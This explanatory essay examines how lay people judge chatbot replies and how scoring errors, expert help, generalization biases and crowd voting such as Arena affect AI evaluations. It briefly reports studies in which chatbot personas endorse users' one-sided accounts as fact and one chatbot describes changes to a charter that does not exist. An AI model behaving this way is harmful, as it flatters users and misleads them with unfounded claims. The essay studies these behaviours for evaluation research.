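A chatbot can comfort an upset user while also confirming an unfair view of what happened. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, examined whether lay readers notice this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. The researchers grouped what the replies did into three behaviors:

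- **Soothe:** comforting the user, for example by saying that their frustration makes sense
- **Reframe:** offering another way to see the situation, for example that the other person may have been under stress
- **Endorse:** agreeing with the user's view of who is to blame or what others intended, for example by stating as fact that a partner doesn't respect them

Endorsing a complaint is sometimes appropriate, because some complaints are fair, but the chatbot has heard only one side. According to two LLM judges, both personas soothed more than the default. The friend persona also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist persona endorsed less and reframed more. The differences were modest. For example, the share of replies that presented guesses about people's motives or the future as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend persona than for the therapist persona.

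Chi and colleagues then compared trained and untrained readers. Two raters from a university counseling program rated 60 replies, and 94 American adults from the research platform Prolific rated 90, including those 60. Each lay participant read one post and its three replies, so each reply received about three lay ratings. Both groups answered yes-or-no questions about specific behaviors, three each for Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The answers on which both trained raters agreed served as the reference.

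Sensitivity is the share of confirmed cases that the lay majority correctly identified. Specificity is the share of confirmed absences that it correctly identified.

| Behavior | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.47 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.46 |

The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 confirmed cases of endorsement, or 60%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge. Their agreement was 0.40 for endorsement and 0.80 for soothing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving out the cases on which the trained raters disagreed probably made the lay raters look more accurate than they would be on borderline replies.

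Lay participants also rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, so someone who compared the personas by helpfulness would learn almost nothing about endorsement. But participants may have noticed the endorsement and not minded it, so these ratings don't show that they overlooked it. They were also reading replies to a stranger's problem, and the study did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

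### How scoring errors shrink a difference

Suppose someone uses lay majorities like these to measure how often a chatbot endorses its users' views. If p is the true share of replies that do so, then:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the real cases that the readers catch, and the second counts their false alarms. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 86%, a true rate of 30% gives an observed rate of 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.14 = 27.8%. A true rate of 50% gives 37%, so a real increase of 20 points looks like an increase of about nine.

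When the true rate rises by one percentage point, readers catch another 0.60 points of real cases but raise 0.14 points fewer false alarms, so the observed rate rises by 0.46 points. This shrink factor, 0.46, equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who says "yes" equally often whether or not the behavior is present. With these lay majorities, a chatbot that never endorses scores 14% and one that always does scores 60%, so the observed rate falls between those two figures whatever the true rate is.

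The observed rate of 27.8% is close to the true rate of 30% only because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out. They would cancel exactly if the true rate were about 26%. Getting one rate nearly right is therefore no evidence that a scoring rule is good.

A smaller difference is also harder to detect. A tester would need about 90 items per version to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 50% with perfect scoring, but about 400 with these lay majorities.

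The shrink factor is nearly the same for all three behaviors, which complicates the claim that lay readers are especially bad at spotting endorsement. They missed more endorsement than soothing, but they also raised fewer false alarms about it, so they may just have wanted stronger evidence before saying "yes." However, individual lay raters agreed with one another much less about endorsement (0.08) than about soothing (0.29) or reframing (0.27).

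A person testing alone has no majority to rely on. If the raters were equally skilled and made independent errors, these majority-of-three results would imply a shrink factor of only about 0.33 for each rater, and the 20-point rise would look like about seven points. Raters probably share some errors, in which case a lone rater would do somewhat better than this.

### Correcting the observed rate

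Anyone who knows a scoring rule's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 37%, this gives (0.37 + 0.86 − 1) / 0.46 = 50%. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI systems.

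The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Even if the specificity is exactly right, if the true sensitivity for endorsement could be from 42% to 75%, an observed rate of 37% could correspond to a true rate from 82% (at 42% sensitivity) down to 38% (at 75%).

Good scoring rules can have this problem too. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a rapid HIV test with an estimated sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9%. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 5.3% tested positive, and the correction lowers this to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the corrected estimate, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

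To measure their own sensitivity, the parent needs recipes known to contain nuts. Asking a dietitian to recheck only the recipes that the parent failed would reveal false alarms but no misses. If 5% of recipes contained nuts, a random sample of 40 would include only about two of them. A more efficient method is to have a dietitian mix ten recipes with hidden nuts into a larger set. If the parent caught six of the ten, the 95% interval for their sensitivity would run from 31% to 83%. That is too wide for a precise correction, but the result would show that the parent's marks can't be trusted for this purpose.

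The correction also doesn't identify the missed cases. If it shows that about ten of the family's 200 recipes contain nuts and the parent has found six, the parent knows that roughly four of the recipes they passed contain nuts, but not which ones.

When a test finds no failures, how reassuring that is depends on the parent's sensitivity. With perfect scoring, ten passes give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. If the parent notices nuts only 60% of the time, the bound rises to 43%. If the sensitivity is unknown, there is no bound, because someone who never notices nuts would pass every recipe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the same point about an LLM judge for a deployed customer-transaction system, where a reported failure rate of zero gives no information about the true rate without independent human checks.

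Comparing two systems adds another problem, because readers may be better at spotting faults in one than in the other. Suppose chatbot A endorses users' views in 50% of its replies and chatbot B in 40%, but A's wording is so gentle that readers catch only 40% of its cases, compared with 80% of B's. If readers raise no false alarms, they flag 20% of A's replies and 32% of B's, so A looks better although it is worse. Correcting both figures with the same sensitivity (the share of cases readers catch) doesn't change the order.

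*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal when LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a shrink factor of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. So before claiming that one chatbot is safer, the parent should check that they can spot nuts equally well in both chatbots' recipes.

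### Lay and expert judges of writing

Writing quality can't be checked against a factual record such as an ingredient list, so lay readers and experts can disagree without either group being wrong. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the two groups' judgments of passages of 200 to 450 words written in the style of 50 well-known authors. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading graduate writing programs, wrote the human versions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the AI versions from the same instructions and sample passages.

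The same 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work. The 131 lay judges were college-educated people from the US and UK. Nobody was told which passages were AI-written. Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair, and the majority decided. In a second round, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

| Share of pairs in which the majority preferred the human text | Experts | Lay judges |
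|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, AI given sample passages | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Writing quality, AI trained on the author's works | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closeness to the author's style, AI given sample passages | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closeness to the author's style, AI trained on the author's works | 18.9% | 20.0% |

In the first round, experts strongly preferred the human texts, while lay judges split so evenly that chance could explain the difference. Experts also agreed with one another far more (0.41 to 0.67 on writing quality, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for lay judges). Lay judges often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts wrote longer explanations and more often cited particular lines, images or features of the narrator's voice. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is known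 for long sentences.

That complaint is a mistake if the task is to judge how well the passage imitates Wallace, but a reasonable preference if the reader is choosing something to enjoy. Users don't need an expert to test whether a chatbot writes stories they like, but they do need one to support a claim that it writes well by literary standards. The low agreement among lay judges suggests that a different group of five might often have chosen differently.

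The gap nearly disappeared in the second round, when both groups usually preferred the AI text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the extra training removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognize AI writing. If so, the experts' advantage depended partly on flaws in the models of the time. The expert judges came from similar programs, so their agreement may partly reflect shared taste.

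### Length, references and other surface cues

When people can't judge a quality directly, they may rely on something easier to see. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators assess answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat over three rounds. The evaluators belonged to the research team, whose members all work in communication technology and related fields, so they were not laypeople.

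The evaluators tended to give higher ratings to longer answers and to answers with more references, even when the references were irrelevant or did not work. They also mixed up the criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness because it lacked depth. In the third round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes as if there were something to compare, and none of the evaluators reported this.

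The study had three evaluators and didn't vary length alone, so it can't show how much length or references raised the scores. Longer answers may also have been better in some other way. But the study does show that general academic training doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, and that giving people separate criteria doesn't ensure that they judge each one separately.

An older experiment found a similar focus on form. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 people on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk whether people or language models had written certain stories, news articles and recipes. The participants were right 57.9% of the time when the AI texts came from GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. In a sample of their explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style,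 and 25% concerned content.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new participants. The most effective used three practice texts with explanations. It doubled the share of content-based reasons participants gave for their judgments, but raised accuracy only to 55%, because participants also had to know which content indicated that a model had written the text.

These results are now dated, and recognizing an AI text is different from judging its quality. An obvious clue can make recognition easy. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers from physicians and ChatGPT to questions about medication, and even the beginner-level evaluation identified 69 of 70 chatbot answers. The chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77, so length alone may have been enough to identify many of them. Length is much less useful for judging whether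 medical advice is right.

### When lay judges do well

In *But it sounded confident*, lay participants read AI-generated medical advice for various symptoms. They generally trusted accurate advice and often recognized inaccurate advice as wrong. Accuracy affected their trust more than any other factor in the study, and it made little difference whether the advice sounded confident or tentative.

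Lay and expert judges can also agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated language models' answers higher than those of licensed therapists on qualities such as clarity, encouragement and respect. A reader can judge these qualities from the text alone, but judging endorsement depends partly on whether the chatbot had good grounds for agreeing.

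*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a less consistent pattern for medical answers. Ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude similarly favorable ratings. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when five physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete. With Gemini, they tended to place more trust in answers that the physicians considered more accurate. The sample is too small to explain the difference, but the results show that the relationship between lay and expert ratings can change from one chatbot to another. Fiedler found that a shared correction can fail when this relationship changes.

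### The user's authority over personal fit

The user's own judgment is the standard for whether an answer fits them personally, so the question is whether anyone else can reproduce that judgment. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, using MyScholarQA, a research assistant they built. It infers a user's interests from papers the user has chosen, suggests ways to tailor a report to those interests, and then writes the report.

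The researchers first tested the assistant with simulated users and LLM judges. It did well; for example, the judge rated 97% of the statements in its user profiles as accurate. Then 21 computer science researchers used it in 90-minute interviews and gave 1,044 verdicts on the profiles, suggestions and reports. They were satisfied 73% of the time. Their complaints revealed nine common problems that the earlier tests had missed, such as suggestions that were too narrow and profiles that applied something from one paper to all of the user's work.

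Balepur and colleagues next asked four LLM judges to predict which outputs the users had liked. For each output a user disliked, the researchers included two that the same user liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that, although they had the same background material as the users and six worked examples. The researchers made the task harder by choosing one of the liked outputs to resemble the disliked one in style, and they acknowledge that judges with more training might do better. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with experiments that use language models in place of users, including the one by Itzhak and colleagues with the simulated beginner.

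These participants were technical users and experts in their own subjects, but the argument for trusting their judgment doesn't depend on that. A computer scientist knows whether a report is too vague for their project, just as a parent knows whether a recipe takes too long for a weeknight.

In the same interviews, participants could say whether they liked a report, but not whether it was complete. The reports highlighted the passages based on each suggestion the user had chosen. When nothing was highlighted, some participants assumed that no relevant research existed, although the tool might have failed to find it. Participants also had to guess how useful the report would be later, which is hard to do in an interview.

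### What a parent can judge in a recipe

The parent can divide the qualities of a recipe by what it would take to judge them.

| How the parent can judge it | Examples |
|---|---|
| By reading or tasting | The steps are clear, the local shop sells the ingredients, and the children like the dish |
| By checking with some effort | No ingredient is on the clinic's list of foods to avoid, the cake rises, and a cited source exists and supports the recipe's claim |
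| Only with training or expert help | An unfamiliar ingredient is safe for this child, a week of meals provides enough nutrients, and a reply about the allergy itself is medically sound |

A good reference can make a quality much easier to judge. A parent who has never heard of marzipan can still find it on a list written by an expert, which raises the parent's sensitivity without requiring them to learn dietetics. The list won't always be enough, though, because a recipe may call for a shop-bought pastry case whose ingredients the parent hasn't seen.

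The parent should therefore allow a third mark, "can't tell", alongside pass and fail. If they read 40 recipes and find 33 with only ingredients they know to be safe, two with nuts and five they can't judge, the failure rate is between 5% and 17.5%, assuming the passes and fails are marked correctly. A dietitian who has time for only a few recipes can start with those five, then check some of the 33 passes for any the parent passed by mistake.

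Expert help matters most when the chatbot gives the answer the parent hopes to hear. Suppose the parent writes that the child ate an almond biscuit last week without reacting and has probably outgrown the allergy. If the chatbot warmly agrees, its reply will probably seem clear and helpful. The parent can see that the chatbot agreed, but only the child's allergy clinic can determine whether it should have.

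## What people conclude from the results they see

Suppose a dietitian has confirmed all 40 of the parent's marks. The parent still has to decide what those results imply about recipes they haven't asked for yet, and perhaps about whether the same chatbot can plan a school lunch or explain a medicine label. Statistics can help only if the new requests resemble the old ones. For other requests, the conclusion depends on the parent's sense of which tasks are alike. Several experiments have measured how accurate people's sense of this is for AI systems.

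### From one question to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how likely people think a system is to answer one question correctly after they see its answer to another. The paper calls this relationship the human generalization function. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may become more confident that it can do school arithmetic, but not that it knows Japanese literature.

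The researchers surveyed people on Prolific. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

When the researchers paired questions at random, most respondents didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those. On 492 new pairs, BERT's predictions had an AUC of 0.81. This is the probability that BERT ranks a pair that changed most people's minds above one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was correct had an AUC of 0.60. People therefore seem to generalize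 in fairly regular ways. The 0.81 is probably too high, though, because the new pairs came only from the top and bottom 1% of BERT's predictions, and the pairs in between are harder to predict.

### How a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, so a user soon learns to use it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The same user sees it do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, concludes that it is good at mathematics, and asks it single-variable calculus questions too. If the three kinds of question are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it can do more than the first model.

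To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well their performance would match people's expectations. They used BERT to predict how confident people would be, and nobody chose tasks for these models. For users willing to rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. For users who need to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, while Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

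At the 99% threshold, the score almost entirely reflects how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only about one percentage point of doubt, which could be due to chance with 500 sampled pairs. The low scores of all eight models are more informative, because they mean that, by BERT's estimate, people would be more than 60% confident, on average, about questions the models got wrong.

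These models are now obsolete, so their ranking is only of historical interest. The calculus example applies to any system with uneven abilities, because people can gain trust in it on one task and lose that trust on another.

A chatbot's explanations may not help people predict what it will do either. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanation of an earlier answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A parent who asks why the chatbot left out the almonds and gets a sensible reply may feel much surer about the next recipe without good reason.

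### Treating human difficulty as AI difficulty

When a student solves a hard equation, a teacher can usually assume that the student can add fractions. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason about AI the same way. They gave 414 problems from international school mathematics tests to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of online participants who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and the average participant solved 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard a problem was for humans barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

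About 900 other participants then predicted ChatGPT's performance. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. They also reacted to single results as if a problem's difficulty for humans mattered. By the paper's regression estimates, seeing ChatGPT solve one of the hardest problems raised their confidence that it would solve another problem by roughly 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their confidence by about five points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

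More recent work suggests that how hard people find a task weakly predicts whether AI systems will succeed at it. *CREATE* (2026) compared people with eleven models on visual puzzles. Fewer models solved the puzzles that people rated as harder, but the correlation was only −0.33. People solved 26 of 80 puzzles that every model missed, and models solved nine that no participant could. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes Japanese quiz systems that answer more than 90% of questions correctly but miss some that most people find easy.

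People can keep thinking this way even after seeing many results. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems one at a time to either a person or an AI system, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, only 55% of participants ended with that policy, and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% ended with the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything.

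The same researchers also ran an experiment with 905 current or expecting parents, using real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were closer to the question than others. In the paper's hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. One wrong answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and another recommends a brand of baby food. After seeing mistakes that were closer to the question, 49% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% after seeing mistakes that were further from it.

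Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction a mistake, because Dewey answers most questions well. But participants who had seen only its errors couldn't know that, and with another chatbot a wildly irrelevant answer might be a sign of a more serious fault than an equally useless answer that was closer to the topic.

### Learning from a series of results

People also tend to assume an AI system has a single level of ability. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 Mechanical Turk workers answer 16 sets of trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another player, who was either a person or an AI system of similar accuracy. Two-thirds of participants then saw the actual scores.

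Even with this feedback, participants expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. They noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but after all 16 sets, their estimates for each topic were still too close to its overall average. A parent who makes the same mistake with a chatbot that writes good dessert recipes and bad curry recipes will trust its curry recipes too much.

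People also carry beliefs about an AI system from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 participants use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. If a participant's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable when the same system does both tasks. But within each task, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires, so a mistaken starting estimate would take longer to correct.

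Learning is even harder when people aren't told which answers were right. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. With feedback after each question, they followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so they had not learned to distrust the wrong one.

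The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial with 90 students, average accuracy was 47% on two-option questions, so participants had little chance of spotting a wrong answer by themselves. The parent who approves marzipan is similarly unlikely to spot the error.

### Expecting the system to choose as you would

Many requests leave a choice to the system, and users may assume that it shares their preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested this in January 2025 with 300 Americans recruited on Prolific. Participants made nine choices involving small sums of money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice that an AI chatbot, in fact GPT-4o, would make on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

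Participants gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Participants also projected their own tastes onto the chatbot. Someone who gave ten tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. Everyone was predicting the same number, so differences that followed their own tastes could only make the predictions less accurate. Participants' choices also predicted their guesses about a similar problem they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers. The effect varied little with experience of AI. A second group of 300 projected their tastes onto other people to a similar extent, but their predictions were more accurate.

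Participants saw none of GPT-4o's choices before predicting them, so the experiment measures the expectations people have before they test a system. Those expectations can affect which test items they write. A parent who leaves out any ingredient they are unsure about may assume the chatbot does too, and never test a dish that contains such an ingredient.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

If people judge AI by how hard tasks are for humans, errors on easy tasks should put them off more than errors on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves,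 which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors lower people's bids | Confirmed |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | Not confirmed |
| That difference is larger when there are several errors | Not confirmed |
| Three errors on easy tasks lower bids about as much as five on hard tasks, or more | Confirmed |
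| One error on an easy task lowers bids about as much as three on hard tasks, or more | Not confirmed |

Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. The fourth hypothesis provides little support for the theory because the researchers counted two bids as about equal if they were within five cents. Two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, so the hypothesis could be true even if difficulty made no difference.

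The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of difficulty, because its margin of error allows for one about as large as the effect of two extra errors. Errors on easy tasks lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy tasks.

These results are compatible with those of Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants saw a single result and reported a belief, whereas Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten results with an obvious pattern and then risked money. People may judge an AI by how hard tasks are for humans mainly when they have little other evidence, which is often true of someone trying out a chatbot.

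Going from one error to five cut the tool's observed success rate from 90% to 50% and the expected reward by 20 cents, but bids fell by only six cents. People may have reacted too little, as participants did in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. But they also had to write their own requests, so they may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's.

### From counting letters to checking recipes

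Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA course but failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Suppose the parent asks the chatbot to count them, gets the wrong answer, and concludes that it can't check a recipe for nuts. This conclusion follows only if a chatbot that miscounts letters is also likely to miss nuts in a recipe.

That premise is plausible for people, since an adult who can't count the letters in a word would probably struggle with an ingredient list. But language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so a model can miscount letters and still recognize almond flour.

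How much the failure should matter depends on how often good and bad recipe checkers fail the letter question. Suppose the parent initially thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be either. If 60% of bad checkers and 2% of good ones would miscount, the failure raises the probability that this is a bad checker from 50% to 97%. If the figures are 60% and 50%, the probability rises only to 55%.

To support the premise, someone would have to give many chatbots both tasks and find that the ones that miscount letters also miss more nuts. The parent could far more easily test recipe checking directly, using recipes that a dietitian knows contain hidden nuts. If a bad checker misses the nuts in 30% of such recipes and a good one in 1%, a single miss raises the probability that the checker is bad to 97%.

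If the chatbot answered the letter question with the wrong number and without hesitation, that one answer still shows the parent that it can sound sure and be wrong. This is a good reason to check its recipes for nuts, but it isn't evidence that they contain any.

The opposite inference relies on the same kind of premise, but it is more dangerous because it leads people to check less. A parent who gets an excellent explanation of how the immune system reacts to almonds may conclude that the chatbot can surely keep almonds out of a cake.

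### Whether this is a fault in the test

One could object that these are mistakes in interpreting results, so they don't show that non-experts write bad tests. The letter question is a good test of counting letters, whatever the parent concludes from it.

The objection fails because a test includes the claim being tested, as well as the items and a scoring rule. A letter question is a poor test of a claim about recipes, just as a single prompt is a poor test of a new chatbot instruction.

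Writing the claim down first removes much of the problem. Suppose the parent writes, "When we mention the allergy in the request, this chatbot leaves tree nuts out of the kinds of dinner we usually ask for." The letter question and the explanation of the immune system are then plainly irrelevant. It is also clear that good results would not support a claim about school lunches or medicine labels. None of these experiments had participants write down a claim first, so it is uncertain how much this would help in practice.

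Even for a narrow claim, the parent has to decide what counts as "the kinds of dinner we usually ask for". They may group dishes by cuisine, while the chatbot's errors may depend on whether an ingredient has "nut" or "almond" in its name. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players swapping positions in a soccer team, then failed a problem with almost the same wording. The parent can avoid this judgment for old requests by drawing items at random from old chats, but they still have to assume that next month's requests will be similar.

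The parent can test that judgment too by writing down which dishes they expect the chatbot to get wrong before reading its replies, then comparing the list with the results. If most of the failures are in dishes they expected it to get right, their sense of which dishes are alike is a poor guide to this chatbot's mistakes, and they should apply the results only to dishes they have tested.

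## Tests pooled from crowds and communities

A parent working alone can test only the dishes they think of and spot only the ingredients they recognize. If a thousand parents pooled their tests of the same chatbot, they would cover far more dishes, and some of them would know that marzipan contains almonds. Pooling nearly eliminates some kinds of error, leaves others unchanged, and can make a few worse.

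### Which errors average out

Suppose each parent estimates the chatbot's failure rate and is typically off by 14 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates is typically off by only 1.4 points. If the errors of any two parents have a correlation of r, the formula for N parents is:

typical error of the average = 14 × √(r + (1 − r) / N)

If the parents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 parents is typically off by 7.8 points, and the average of a million by 7.7. The average of a million is only slightly more accurate than the average of three parents whose errors are independent.

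Errors from luck, odd phrasing and carelessness are mostly independent, so their combined effect shrinks as the crowd grows. Errors are correlated when parents share a blind spot, such as not knowing what goes into a korma, or when the same experience led them all to take part. If most parents join after a bad recipe, their requests will overrepresent the dishes that go wrong, and recruiting more parents in the same way won't fix this.

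The rule for combining judgments matters too. Suppose only 40% of parents would notice the almonds in a certain cake, and each judges it independently. If 101 parents vote on whether the cake is safe, the majority will wrongly pass it 98% of the time. If a single objection is enough to send the recipe to a dietitian, three parents will catch the almonds 78% of the time. The second rule produces more false alarms for the dietitian to sort out, but it prevents the majority from overruling the few who notice a problem.

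### How votes become a ranking

The best-known pooled test is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Each vote is a one-item test of a comparison claim, scored by the visitor's preference. Visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

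Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that:

probability that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C equally often, their strengths are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. A should then beat C 80% of the time, even if voters have never compared them directly. The leaderboard converts strengths to points, and on the usual scale a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

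Small leads therefore mean very little. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives the overall ranking for November 16 to 22 in its weekly summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503. By the formula, voters who prefer one answer would choose Gemini 4 Carbon over Gemini 4 Argon 51% of the time, and over Claude Fable 5.2 53% of the time.

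Reliably detecting a 51% preference takes about 20,000 direct votes, more than any single user could cast. Pooling votes solves the problem of the parent who can't tell a 7 to 3 split from luck. But even a huge number of votes may not settle the order of models that are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing as few as three votes in 100,000 can change which model comes first. The removed votes are the most influential ones, not a random sample, and the result depends on how close the scores are, so it is a warning only about first place.

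### What voters ask and what they reward

Arena's visitors choose whether to take part and what to ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the site's users as skewed toward developers. It cites a released sample of 33,000 conversations that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Many prompts are also repeats. Removing exact and near duplicates from 197,217 single-turn conversations cut the number by about 20% in an average month, so a million votes can cover fewer than a million distinct prompts.

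The mix of prompts also changes over time, which can distort the rankings when Arena retires a model. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model retired before this shift keeps a score based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others, because some of their recorded wins and losses came only from the old mix.

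Voters also respond to an answer's formatting and vocabulary. France's culture ministry and its digital affairs department run a similar site, Compar:IA. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), whose first author works there, analyzed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. It accounted for which model wrote each answer, the answer's length and its other measured features. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. An answer whose vocabulary was more varied by one standard deviation had 17% higher odds.

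With an 11% increase in odds, the bolder answer wins an otherwise even contest 52.6% of the time. That small advantage equals 18 points on the usual rating scale, and only 24 points separated first from seventh place on Arena in November. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for presentation, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten ranks, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell by 48.

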